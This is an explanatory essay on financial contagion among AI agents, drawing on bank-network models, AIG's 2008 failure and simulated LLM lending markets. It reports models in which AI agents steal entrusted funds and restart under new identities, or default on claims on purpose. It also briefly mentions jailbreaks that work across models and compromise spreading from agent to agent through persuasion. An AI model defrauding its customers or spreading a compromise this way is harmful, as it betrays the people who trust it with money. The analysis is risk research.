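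Some evidence suggests that real banks behave this way. *Counterparty Choice, Interconnectedness, and Bank Risk-taking* (Ellul and Kim, 2022) uses confidential regulatory data and finds that banks tend to choose densely connected non-bank counterparties and do not hedge those exposures. Banks were also more likely to deal with riskier counterparties where they had the most at stake.

### AIG in September 2008

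American International Group (AIG), a large US insurance company, had sold credit default swaps through a financial subsidiary. Many of them covered bundles of mortgages and other loans. AIG thought it would almost never have to pay, and it set aside little money in case it did.

Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the mortgage bundles lost market value or if rating agencies lowered AIG's credit rating. When US house prices fell, the bundles lost value together, and buyers with separate contracts called for collateral at the same time. The falling values also weakened AIG, and on 15 September 2008 the agencies downgraded it, which led to further calls. AIG was also running short of cash because of another business, which lent out securities.

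Acharya and Bisin describe how each buyer then realised that AIG's protection was worth far less than it had seemed. They think a default by AIG would probably have caused many others. They also suggest that the swaps did damage before the crisis, because lenders with cheap protection on their mortgages had less reason to limit their mortgage lending.

On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion. Most of this was lending and investment that the government later recovered, and by the end of 2012 the Treasury had reported an overall gain of $22.7 billion. But the public had carried a risk that AIG's customers had paid AIG to take.

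Acharya and Bisin argue that the opacity of these private markets may be part of the reason AIG could build up such large exposures. AIG's 2007 annual report did give the face value of its main swap portfolio, more than $500 billion, but outsiders had a much harder time working out how much collateral AIG might owe, to whom and when.

### Agents that can walk away

An AI agent might be able to abandon its debts and reopen the next day under another name, which AIG could not do. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that an agent's entry in the ERC-8004 registry need not lead to a person or company that anyone can hold responsible. They ask when reputation alone is enough to keep such an agent honest.

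In their model, an agent's reputation consists of its average score and the depth of the track record behind it, and both bring in business. In each period, the agent can either serve its customers for a fee or steal part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. A better reputation increases both the future income the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal.

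In some settings of their simulations, an agent cheats because it earns more that way than by staying honest. The fee is 6 percent of the money handled, a dishonest agent can take 70 percent, and the agent values income 10 percent less for each period it has to wait. If the largest volume an agent can attract is $1,000 a period, restarting under a new identity costs $50. An agent with that volume earns $60 a period by staying honest, which is worth $600 in total. If it cheats, it takes $700, pays $50 to restart and gets about $5 worth of business afterwards, for a total of about $655.

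An agent handling $400 would stay honest, because honesty is worth $240 to it and cheating about $235. The two are worth the same when it handles about $446. Under these settings, a customer who looks for the agent with the best reputation finds the one with the most to gain from stealing. These calculations apply to the limiting case in which reputations change extremely slowly.

A more patient agent may have reason to stay honest. If it discounted future income by only 5 percent per period, honesty would be worth $1,200 at the largest volume, and cheating would not pay. Requiring the agent to post a stake can also make honesty more profitable. Suppose the agent handling $1,000 has to lock up $100, which it loses if it cheats, and locking up the money costs it $3 a period. Honesty is then worth $570 and cheating about $555.

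The stake has a drawback for customers. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never makes agents that stay honest work harder and may make them work less hard, because each extra piece of business is less profitable. They also find that making a cheat rebuild its reputation from nothing generally deters more cheating than letting it keep part of its old one.

The paper is about agents that provide services, and it has no market data. The same reasoning could be tried on an underwriter, which may be tempted not to pay when claims arrive. Suppose a guarantor has a hundred policies of $1,000 each, and each earns $5 a month above its expected loss. If the guarantor discounts future income by 1 percent a month, this $500 monthly income makes its future business worth about $50,000. In an ordinary month two traders fail and it owes $2,000, so it is better off paying to protect its reputation.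 If 60 traders fail in one month, it owes $60,000, and defaulting is cheaper than paying even if it has the money.

Concern for its reputation would thus lead an underwriter to pay scattered claims, but not to pay when many arrived together. This wrong-way risk comes from the underwriter's choice not to pay, so checking its balance would not reveal it. Only money locked beyond the underwriter's reach would still be available to claimants. Gatta and colleagues do not prove this about insurers, so it remains a conjecture, though the arithmetic is simple.

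### New models and shared purses

A guarantor's owner or model supplier can also replace its model while the guarantor keeps its name and track record. Suppose the old model correctly put the traders' chance of failure at 2 percent and the new one puts it at 1 percent. The guarantor adds its usual 25 percent loading to the wrong figure and charges $12.50 for cover that costs it $20 on average. With a hundred policies it loses $750 a month, which would use up a reserve of $10,400 in about 14 months. Until then it pays every claim, so a registry of past performance shows a perfect record.

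Human insurers also change their people and methods, but they seldom replace their whole pricing staff overnight. A buyer who relies on a track record needs to know which model produced it.

One owner could run ten copies of an agent as guarantors, under ten names but with a single wallet. A buyer who takes $100 of cover from each depends on that wallet for all $1,000, even though the risk appears to be spread across ten underwriters. If the wallet holds $300 and all ten guarantees fall due, the buyer gets at most $300, and less if other customers claim first.

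The owner could instead give each copy a small wallet and put each in a separate company. When one copy runs out of money, the owner lets it default and keeps the money in the other nine wallets. Gatta and colleagues warn that one operator may be able to run many identities cheaply, though they don't study underwriters that do so.

### What a public ledger could show

Public blockchains could address much of this problem, because anyone can read the reserves, policies and payments that a smart contract records on them. AIG's swaps were private contracts, and a buyer in 2008 had no comparable record of what AIG had promised other customers. Gong expects finance between agents to produce records that others can verify, including who authorised an action and whether the service was delivered.

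Acharya and Bisin's model shows why this could help. If buyers can see how much cover an insurer has sold, they can pay less per unit once it has sold more than it can pay. An insurer that can pay out on only 10 units but sells 20 gets half the price for each. It collects no more in total premiums than if it had sold 10, and it also faces bankruptcy costs, so it has no reason to sell more than 10. Software could impose the same limit by refusing to issue a policy that would take the insurer's promises above what it could pay in the bad state. The same reasoning is the theoretical case for the central clearing that reformers proposed after 2008.

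Mutual underwriting needs far more visibility than that, because its insurers also buy cover. A guarantor's ability to pay depends on its insurer's, which depends on that insurer's own insurer. Acharya and Bisin show that in such a market prices generally have to reflect the positions of everyone in the chain. They accept that this much transparency may be too costly or infeasible in some markets.

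A ledger also records only what people put on it. Two agents can agree on a guarantee by private message without changing the guarantor's visible reserve, and one owner can hold ten addresses without the ledger showing that they are linked.

Even a complete list of policies and balances would not show how likely the insurer is to fail in the same month as the agent it covers, which is the probability that matters most to the buyer. It also would not show whether the two run on the same model. For the $100 policy, a buyer could confirm the size of the reserve and the insurer's 1 percent failure rate and still not know whether the cover was worth $1.98 or $1.00.

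## Failures with a common cause

The saving from a shared reserve depends on the agents it covers failing for different reasons. If one fault can make many of them fail at once, adding more agents to the pool eventually stops making it safer.

### How much risk a pool can remove

Suppose n policies have the same average loss and the same variance, σ². Variance measures how widely losses scatter around their average, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical deviation. The correlation between the losses on any two policies is ρ, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

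The variance of the total loss is the sum of n variances, one for each policy, and n(n − 1) covariances, two for each pair of policies. Each covariance equals ρσ². The average loss is the total divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by n²:

variance of the average loss = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As the pool grows, σ²/n shrinks towards zero and (1 − 1/n)ρσ² rises towards ρσ². The variance of the average loss therefore approaches ρσ², which is zero only if losses are uncorrelated. If ρ is positive, the standard deviation never falls below σ√ρ, however many policies the insurer sells.

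Suppose each policy has a 1 percent chance of a $1,000 claim in a month, so the expected loss is $10 per policy. If the policies are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is $3.15 with 1,000 policies and 10 cents with a million. If the correlation between policies is 0.024, the standard deviation is $15.76 with 1,000 policies and still $15.45 with a million. Such a correlation is easy to miss. It means that when one agent has a claim, the chance that any other given agent has one too is about 3.4 percent instead of 1 percent.

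*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independent losses among six conditions that make a risk insurable. Insurers do cover hurricanes, which hit many houses at once, partly by limiting how much coverage they sell on any one coast. They can do this because they know where the houses are, but an insurer of AI agents may not know which of its customers depend on the same model.

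### From 21 claims to 146

To decide how much to hold in reserve, an insurer needs to know how many claims it could face in a bad month. One measure is the 99.9 percent level, the smallest number of claims that it will exceed in no more than one month in a thousand. For 1,000 independent policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim each month, that level is 21.

Analysts of loan portfolios use a one-factor model to allow for a common cause. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) credits the model to Vasicek and Gordy. International bank capital rules use a version of it, also at the 99.9 percent level.

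1. Give each agent a hidden score for the month, drawn from a standard bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent has a claim if its score is below −2.33, because 1 percent of the curve lies below that point.
2. Build the score from two independent parts, √0.2 × M + √0.8 × e. Every agent has the same M, which stands for the common cause, while e is the agent's own luck. The square roots keep the standard deviation at 1 and make the correlation between any two scores 0.2.
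3. Pick a very bad month for the common cause. M falls below −3.09 only once in a thousand months.
4. With M at −3.09, an agent has a claim if √0.8 × e is below −2.33 + √0.2 × 3.09, which is −0.94. Dividing by √0.8 gives e below −1.06, and the chance of that is 14.6 percent.
5. Once M is fixed, only the agents' own luck differs, so their failures are independent again. In a large pool, the share that fails will be close to 14.6 percent, or 146 out of 1,000.

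In one line, with p for the chance of a claim and r for the correlation between scores:

share of policies with a claim = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √r × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − r)]

Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point below which a given share lies. The formula is exact only for an infinitely large pool. For a pool of 1,000 policies, the true level is a claim or two higher.

The 0.2 is the correlation between hidden scores. The variance formula uses the correlation between claims, which is only about 0.024, as in the earlier example. Using 0.2 instead would put the floor at about $44.50 rather than $15.45.

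In the one-factor model, most months have fewer claims than they would if the policies were independent. The median month has about 5 claims, half the average, so an insurer that sets its premium after a year of ordinary months will probably charge too little. If it holds enough money to pay 21 claims, it will run short in about one month in eight.

The bell curve is an assumption, and another kind of common cause gives a very different answer. Suppose that each month a fault has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of hitting every agent at once, and that the agents otherwise fail independently. This model can have the same average number of claims, and the same correlation between them, as the one-factor model.

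| Pool of 1,000 policies | Average claims | Standard deviation | 99.9% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | 3.1 | 21 |
| One-factor model, scores correlated at 0.2 | 10 | 15.8 | about 146 |
| Rare fault that hits every agent | 10 | 15.8 | 21 |

With a rare fault, an insurer that holds enough for 21 claims passes the 99.9 percent test, but about once in 340 years it owes 1,000 claims at once. A broken update to a widely used model could look more like this rare fault than like the one-factor model. Expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, reflects this risk. In this pool, the worst one month in a thousand averages about 260 claims.

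### What agents can share

Most agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that their developers rent or download. A flaw in the model or a bad update can reach every agent built on it within hours. Trout and colleagues add that a company can also cause trouble by withdrawing a model, because many businesses then have to switch at about the same time.

Trout and colleagues also claim that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80 percent of deployments. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The paper's appendix uses the same Menlo source for annual business spending on access to models. If the 80 percent is also a share of spending, it does not measure how many agents run on each company's models. One heavy user can outspend thousands of small ones, and a company that runs a free model on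 its own computers may not be counted at all.

Agents that run on different models can still share tools and infrastructure. Trout and colleagues mention a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer data. They also estimate that three companies provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing that agents rely on. Lenders that use the same price feed would all misvalue their collateral if that feed were wrong, whatever models they used.

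An attacker can look for a weakness that many models share. Researchers have demonstrated jailbreaks that work across models and hidden instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. Trout and colleagues say that these remain demonstrations and that none has caused a major loss. They add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which leaves less time for a hidden flaw to do damage. But frequent rebuilding also gives new flaws more chances to appear.

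A common cause can be legal rather than technical. US liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine changed unexpectedly. A ruling that widened liability for AI agents could likewise raise the cost of thousands of otherwise unrelated policies.

Underwriters can also use the same model to judge risk. The guarantor whose new model halved its estimate of the traders' risk would use up its reserve in about 14 months. If ten underwriters with similar customers and reserves all relied on that model, they would run out of money at around the same time. Their prices would be similar, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake, and a reinsurer that used the same model would misprice its own cover too.

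Pooling does not protect an underwriter that charges less than the expected loss, even if the traders fail independently. A larger pool brings the average loss closer to the expected loss, so the underwriter becomes more certain to lose money.

Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It can arise even when everyone chooses sensibly. If one model fails 1 percent of the time and its rival 1.2 percent, each owner has a good reason to pick the first, and an insurer that covers a thousand of their agents then has a thousand that can fail together. Leung and colleagues, who compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, regard dependence on a few foundation models as the clearest new problem for insurers. They worked from insurers' public statements, so their argument about how losses could accumulate is not yet backed by loss data.

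### A menu that moved a market's debt

A shared influence can be as slight as the order of the options on a menu. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, Li (2026; not the actuary of the same name) tested this in 12 matched pairs of simulated markets. Each market had 15 AI borrowers, five on each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). In each of 15 rounds, a borrower could borrow to buy more of the token that served as its collateral, sell collateral to repay debt, or do nothing.

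In one market of each pair, every borrower saw these three actions in the same order. In the other, Li spread the six possible orders among the borrowers. Both markets started with the same loans, borrowers and news.

All four markets whose shared menu listed borrowing first ended with more debt than their partners, and all four that listed repayment first ended with less. Li had chosen the main test in advance. If the order made no difference, only 2 of the 8,100 equally likely ways of assigning orders to markets would have produced a difference this large.

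Averaged over all 12 pairs, debt grew by almost the same amount whether or not borrowers shared an order. But the results were about twice as spread out among the markets with a shared order. The variance formula predicts this, because borrowers' biases partly cancel when they see different menus and add up when they all see the same one.

Li also compared the four borrowing-first markets directly with the four repayment-first ones, but did so after seeing the results, so these comparisons are more tentative. The borrowing-first markets ended with 58 percent more debt, about $11,400 per market against $7,200. Li calculated that if the price of the collateral had suddenly fallen by 30 percent, lenders' write-offs would have been about four times as large in the borrowing-first markets, at $630 per market against $151. No lender lost money during the experiment itself.

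The write-offs differ more than the debts do because lenders lose money only on the most heavily indebted borrowers. In Li's scenario, these are borrowers who owe more than about 65 percent of their collateral's original value. The borrowing-first markets had an average of 4.75 such borrowers out of 15, compared with 2.25 in the others.

A limit on borrowing did not eliminate the effect. Borrowers could not take out a new loan that would bring their debt above 70 percent of their collateral's market value, but no rule made them sell collateral to repay existing debt. Li reran the recorded requests with and without the market's rules. With the rules in place, 41 percent of the difference in borrowing and 93 percent of the difference in repayment remained.

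In this experiment, a design choice that looked harmless pushed many agents' debts in the same direction. The borrowers did not lend to or insure one another, so the experiment did not test what would happen if they owed those debts to other agents.

### The floor in Nagaraj and Lee's argument

Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. In a paper they call preliminary, they argue that a shared foundation model creates a minimum level of risk that neither more agents nor better monitoring can remove. The claim about the number of agents and the claim about monitoring rest on different premises.

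In their argument about the number of agents, Nagaraj and Lee divide each agent's harm into a part caused by a shock that hits all the agents together and a part caused by the agent's own bad luck, which is independent of everyone else's. They assume that the average agent stays just as exposed to the shock however many agents there are. They measure risk by expected shortfall over the worst 5 percent of periods.

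In their example, the shock does 1 unit of harm to each agent and occurs in 3 percent of periods, while each agent's own bad luck does an average of 0.15, so expected harm per agent is 0.18. The worst 5 percent of periods include every shock. In those periods the shock adds an average of 0.03/0.05, or 0.6, to the 0.15 from bad luck, for a total of 0.75 per agent. As the number of agents grows, their own bad luck averages out, but average harm in the worst periods does not fall below 0.75, whereas without the shock it would fall to 0.15.

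The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on the premise that every newcomer is as exposed to the shock as the agents already there. Under that premise, adding more agents cannot dilute the shock. If half the agents were immune to it, the floor would be 0.45. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the mix of agents matters, and they want policy to limit dependence on any single model. But they assume that a shared model produces shocks of this kind, and the theorem cannot establish how often that happens.

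The argument about monitoring applies only to harm that nobody can undo, such as an irrevocable transfer of money. Nagaraj and Lee assume that a monitor acts after the transfer has gone through, which directly implies that monitoring cannot reduce this harm. The only remedies are then to remove the agent's power to cause the harm or to reduce the share of agents exposed to the common shock.

Whether the premise holds depends on when the check takes place. In the Agentic Risk Standard, money can move only after the user or the underwriter signs, so a careful underwriter could stop some bad transfers. Nagaraj and Lee concede that their result weakens in proportion to how often reviewers can block a harmful action. They say the stronger version has to be defended separately for each system. That version is somewhat more plausible if the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, because a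 flaw that leads the agent to request a bad transfer might also lead the reviewer to approve it.

A fault can also become common by spreading from agent to agent. In another of their models, a compromised agent compromises some of the agents it is connected to. If each one compromises fewer than one other agent on average, the outbreak stays small however many agents there are. If the average is above one, the outbreak can reach a large share of the agents. At an average of two, an outbreak that does not die out early reaches about 80 percent of them.

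Dividing the agents into 16 equal groups with no links between them would limit that outbreak to 5 percent of the total if it starts in only one place. An attacker who starts outbreaks in several groups can do more damage.

Failures may spread between agents through persuasion as well as technical links. Suppose an agent infects an average of 0.8 others through shared passwords and tools, which is below the threshold of 1 for a large outbreak. If it also persuades an average of 0.4 others to take the harmful action just by sending them messages, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the agents. The two numbers can be added only if a persuaded agent can then spread the problem by both routes. Otherwise, whether the outbreak grows depends on the larger number, 0.8, and it would stay small.

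The model connects agents at random, and Nagaraj and Lee warn that a different network would change the exact threshold. They chose all the numbers in these examples to illustrate the argument, not as estimates for a real system.

### Whether variety restores independence

Two agents on the same model may still make different mistakes, because their owners give them different prompts, data, tools and limits. Trout and colleagues add that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers keep a backup with another provider. They cite no evidence for either point. A backup is also less useful when a model keeps producing plausible wrong answers than when it stops working, because nobody knows to switch if the answers look right.

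Li's experiment partly supports the objection. Mixing the menus roughly halved the spread of results. Revising the instructions also helped. In a separate test of single decisions, listing borrowing first instead of last raised requests to borrow by 29 percentage points with the original instructions and by 15 points with the revised ones. When Li repeated the market experiment with price news and larger models, the effect of a shared order was about a quarter as large as for the small models.

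But using several models does not guarantee varied decisions. Li gave each of the three small models a third of the borrowers, yet the Llama agents bought 86 percent of the tokens purchased on credit and made every sale of collateral. The Mistral agents bought the rest, and the Qwen agents never traded. If the models' faults were independent, an equal three-way split of these purchases would lower the floor on the standard deviation by 42 percent, but the actual split would lower it by only 13 percent.

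The larger models rarely asked to trade except in rounds with news, when the Llama agents did so in 79 percent of decisions, the Qwen agents in 85 percent and the Gemini agents in 49 percent. News is a good reason to trade, so this does not suggest a fault. But three different models became active at the same times, and a false news report could have reached all of them at once.

Adding models reduces the risk slowly, even when they are fully independent. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, replacing one model with two that have separate 3 percent shocks halves the harm from each shock but nearly doubles how often a shock occurs. The floor falls only from 0.75 to about 0.66. With ten equally popular models, it would be about 0.32, still well above the expected harm of 0.18.

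Nagaraj and Lee also prove that a floor can exist even if every agent runs on a different model. In this version the agents respond to one another's behaviour, and they do so more strongly in times of stress. Each agent's own bad luck is independent, but they all go through the same period of stress, so the extra harm from following one another rises for all of them at the same time. With illustrative numbers, expected harm is 0.17 and the floor is 0.29.

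Nobody has tested whether agents follow one another more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. They report an earlier experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language models repeated a classic test of herding among financial professionals. The models were less inclined than the humans to follow the crowd, acting on private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the humans. When told to maximise profit, the models began to herd when it was profitable, but they passed up most opportunities to do so.

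Hansen and Lee also found a mistake that different models might well share. When they used red for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of all decisions became outright errors, such as buying on bad news, even though the instructions still gave the correct probabilities in full. They think the models picked up a human colour convention from their training. If so, switching to another company's model might not help, because it would also have learned from text written by people.

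An underwriter needs to know how often agents running on different models lose money in the same month, which neither Li nor Nagaraj and Lee measure. Tests of whether models get the same questions wrong could give a first indication, but two agents can make different mistakes and still both lose money when the same price falls.

Insurers will not soon be able to use past claims to estimate the chance of a fault that affects every agent. Nagaraj and Lee point out that such a fault may have happened once or never in the whole record. If an insurer has gone five years without one, the usual 95 percent confidence limit still allows a monthly chance of almost 5 percent.

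## How one default causes others

When an agent defaults, its creditors may default too, even if they don't share the fault that made it fail. Their own creditors may then default in turn. This is called a default cascade. Economists have studied default cascades among banks for decades, often with a model that Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001 in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*.

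### The Eisenberg-Noe model

The amount an agent can pay depends on how much other agents can pay it. If the debts run in a loop, the amount each agent can pay depends partly on its own payment. Eisenberg and Noe showed how to find payments that are consistent with one another.

For each member of the network, the model takes as inputs its outside assets, meaning everything it owns except claims on other members, and the amount it owes each creditor. Three rules then determine how much each member pays.

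- Nobody pays out more than it has (limited liability).
- A member that cannot pay in full hands over everything it has.
- Its creditors share that money in proportion to what it owes them.

Together the rules give one equation for each member i:

payment by i = min(total debts of i, outside assets of i + sum of what the other members pay i)

A clearing vector is a set of payments that satisfies all the equations at once. Eisenberg and Noe proved that one always exists and that it is unique under mild conditions. They also gave a method for finding it, the fictitious default algorithm, which *Optimal Monitoring and Mitigation of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2014) describes step by step.

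1. Assume that everyone pays in full.
2. Find the members that would still be short of money. These are the first-order defaults.
3. Work out the payments again, with those members paying only what they can.
4. If this leaves anyone else short, add them to the list and repeat step 3. Otherwise stop.

Each round adds at least one new default, so a network of N members needs at most N rounds. Members that default in the first round would have failed even if everyone had paid them. Any later default happens only because another member defaulted first.

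### Four agents in a ring

Suppose four agents each hold $20 of outside assets. Each owes $10 to its users and $100 to the next agent, with agent 4 owing agent 1. Each agent therefore has $120 in assets, including the $100 it is owed, and $110 in debts, so its net worth is $10.

Agent 1 loses its $20. It still receives $100 from agent 4, so it can pay 90.9 percent of its debts: $90.91 to agent 2 and $9.09 to its users. Agent 2 now has $110.91, enough to pay the $110 it owes, so agents 3 and 4 are unaffected.

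Agent 1 bears $10 of the $20 loss, agent 2 bears $9.09 and agent 1's users bear the remaining 91 cents. In the basic model, debts redistribute losses without changing the total.

### What default itself destroys

*Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) adds costs of default to the model. A bank that fails has to call in its loans, and some of their value is lost. If default destroys half of a failing agent's assets, the algorithm runs for four rounds.

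| Round | New default | What the agent has | What it pays the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | $100.00 | $45.45 |
| 2 | Agent 2 | $65.45 | $29.75 |
| 3 | Agent 3 | $49.75 | $22.61 |
| 4 | Agent 4 | $42.61 | $19.37 |

The losses then return to agent 1, which expected $100 from agent 4 and will not get all of it. Everyone's payments shrink again, settling at between 7 and 16 percent of what each agent owes. The users receive $5 of their $40. Default costs consumed $55 of the $60 in outside assets that the four agents had left after the original accident.

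Assuming that default destroys half of an agent's assets is harsh, but the agents in the ring have so little to spare that a much smaller loss would also spread. Agent 2 has only 91 cents to spare, so it fails if default destroys more than 1 percent of agent 1's assets. If default destroys more than about 7.7 percent, all four agents fail.

Rogers and Veraart find that default costs can also allow many different clearing vectors for the same debts. Suppose no agent in the ring has lost anything. If all four pay in full, each receives enough to do so. But if each receives only $16.67 from its neighbour, each has $36.67, default destroys half of that, and each can pass on only $16.67 to the next agent. Both outcomes are consistent with the same balance sheets. The fictitious default algorithm finds the better one because it starts by assuming that everyone pays.

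Rogers and Veraart also study when solvent banks would pool money to save a failing one. Agent 1 needs $10 to pay everybody in full. If default destroys half its assets, the other three would lose their entire combined net worth of $30, so a $10 rescue would save them money. If default destroys nothing, only agent 2 loses money, and its $9.09 loss is less than the rescue would cost.

No one has measured default costs for AI agents, so any figure is a guess. A stablecoin issuer can freeze the tokens at an address, and an owner in dispute with creditors might withhold the keys to the agent's wallet. Claims can go unpaid while a verifier decides who is right. A half-finished job may be worth nothing to the customer. An agent that cannot pay for its model also stops all its other work, including profitable jobs.

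A late payment can cause further defaults even if it is eventually made in full. The London arm of Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, repaid its ordinary creditors in full, but they waited years. A creditor with debts due the week Lehman failed could not have used that money to pay them. An agent whose payments fall due within minutes might default over a delay that a bank would hardly notice.

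Software could also reduce the cost of settling a default. If a smart contract holds an agent's assets and has a list of its creditors, it can divide the assets among them in seconds without lawyers. That works for tokens the contract controls, but not for a lawsuit, an unfinished job or a claim on another agent that has stopped responding.

### Dense links and sparse ones

Suppose each of the four agents still owes $100 to other agents, but splits it equally among all three. When agent 1 loses its $20, it underpays each of the others by $3.03, instead of underpaying agent 2 by $9.09. No other agent fails unless default costs exceed 23 percent, compared with 1 percent in the ring. Above 23 percent, however, the other three all fail together.

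Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale argued for spreading debts in *Financial Contagion* (2000). They compared a complete network, in which every bank has claims on every other, with incomplete ones such as a ring. In the complete network, a failing bank's losses are shared among more creditors, so each absorbs less. They also noted that four banks split into two separate pairs can suffer less contagion than four banks in a ring, because losses in one pair cannot spread to the other.

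*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) later showed that the size of the loss determines which pattern is safer. It extended the Eisenberg-Noe model by giving each bank outside creditors, such as depositors, who are paid before other banks. It also assumed that a bank in trouble has to abandon a long-term project. In the simplest version, the bank recovers nothing from the project, so the number of defaults measures the damage.

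In their main results, one bank suffers a loss, all banks are the same size, and the banks owe one another enough for contagion to be possible. The critical size of loss is

ε* = n(a − v)

where n is the number of banks, a is what each normally earns and v is what each owes its outside creditors. The difference, a − v, is a bank's spare money, so ε* is the spare money of the whole system. Below ε*, the complete network has the fewest defaults and the ring has the most. Above it, the complete network becomes as fragile as the ring, and every bank in it defaults.

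The four-agent example shows this if each agent has $50 of outside assets and owes $100 to other agents and $40 to users, who are now paid first. Each of the four has $10 to spare, so ε* is $40. The only default cost included in the table is the abandoned project.

| Pattern of debts | Agent 1 loses $35 | Agent 1 loses $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 agents default; users lose nothing | 4 default; users lose $5 |
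| Each agent owes all the others | 1 defaults; users lose nothing | 4 default; users lose $5 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 default; users lose $15 | 2 default; users lose $25 |

In the complete network, an extra $10 of loss raises the number of defaults from one to four. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England suggested in 2009 that highly connected financial systems might be "robust-yet-fragile" in this way, and Acemoglu and colleagues later proved it.

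In the right-hand column, the separate pairs do better only if the aim is to minimise the number of agents that fail. Agents 3 and 4 escape because agent 1's users absorb $25 of the loss, five times as much as in the other two patterns. Acemoglu and colleagues describe outside creditors as a second shock absorber, which loosely connected networks use more. A bank regulator might accept this if deposit insurance protects the public. An AI agent's users may have no such protection, so a market designed to minimise the number of failed agents could leave them worse off.

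Dense links are a particular problem when several agents suffer losses at once. If p banks lose the same amount together, the critical loss per bank falls to ε*/p. In the example, a flaw that affected two agents at once would reach the critical point by costing each a little over $20, instead of $40. A flaw in a shared foundation model could therefore push a market past the point where its links stop helping, even if no single agent's loss would have.

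Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far each bank is from the one that failed, because counting links does not reliably identify the most dangerous member of a network. A bank's "harmonic distance" is 1 plus the average distance of the banks that owe it money, weighted by how much each owes. In the ring, agent 2 is at a distance of 1 from agent 1, agent 3 at 2 and agent 4 at 3. If the loss is large enough for the first bank to default on its outside creditors, every bank within some critical distance fails too.

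### Sharing risk or spreading it

No pattern is best for losses of every size, so the choice depends on how often large losses happen. Antonio Cabrales, Piero Gottardi and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied this trade-off in a model where firms exchange assets instead of lending. A firm that exchanges assets loses less from its own bad luck but bears part of everyone else's losses.

As a rough example, suppose agent 1 of the four is certain to lose either $35 or $45. With complete links, a $35 loss leads to one default and a $45 loss to four, while separate pairs produce two defaults either way. Complete links therefore produce fewer defaults on average if the chance of the $45 loss is below one third. Even then, someone who most wanted to avoid losing the entire market might choose the pairs.

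Agents may not choose their counterparties well, because each chooses for its own benefit. In an early version of the same research by Acemoglu and colleagues, banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors, because those creditors set the interest rate, but ignore how it would affect the creditors' creditors. Under assumptions about contracts that the researchers consider natural, the resulting network can be worse for everyone than another the banks could have formed. Better software would not fix this, because an agent that perfectly follows its owner's interests has the same reason to ignore its creditors' creditors.

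### Why cascades may be rare

All these examples assume that a bank or agent loses enough to hurt its creditors badly, but there is a serious argument that this seldom happens. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) derives limits on contagion that hold for any pattern of links. Calculating these limits requires only each institution's size, how heavily it has borrowed, and what fraction of its debts it owes to others in the network.

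A simple version of the argument uses the fact that, without default costs, the network cannot create losses. Suppose an agent loses all its outside assets, c. Its own net worth, w, absorbs the first part, so c − w is left for its creditors. Some of them are users. If a fraction β of its debts is to other agents, those agents together bear at most

β × (c − w)

A default can bring down a group of agents only if the loss it passes to them is at least as large as their combined net worth. In the first ring, β is 100/110 and c − w is $10, so other agents can lose at most β(c − w), or $9.09. Each of them has a net worth of $10, so no rearrangement of the debts could have made a second agent fail unless default itself destroyed value.

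Even where contagion is possible, it may add little to the danger. Glasserman and Young call contagion "weak" if a group of firms is no more likely to fail through it than through independent shocks to each firm. They show that it is weak for a wide variety of shocks, because one firm has to lose enough to exhaust its own net worth and everyone else's, and losses that big are very unlikely. They illustrate their results with data on European banks.

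*Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (2006), by Helmut Elsinger, Alfred Lehar and Martin Summer, found a similar pattern in Austria. It simulated shocks to all the country's banks, using data on their loans to one another. In the simulations, banks that failed together mostly did so because they held similar assets, and contagion was rare. When contagion did occur, it could still wipe out a large part of the banking system, and low bankruptcy costs were crucial to containing it.

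The record of human banks gives no reason to expect every default to start a cascade, because something usually has to amplify the loss first. Glasserman and Young list bankruptcy costs, falling asset values and a loss of confidence as amplifiers. Forced sales spread losses through falling asset values, and runs spread them through a loss of confidence.

### How far the argument reaches

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that Glasserman and Young's model limits contagion partly by assumption. The model has no outside creditors who are paid first, which implicitly caps the loss that can reach other banks. In the example of the $45 loss with complete links, all four agents default if users are paid first. If users instead share losses equally with other agents, only agent 1 defaults, and its users lose $10. Giving users priority halves their loss but passes more of it to the other three agents,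 which makes them default too.

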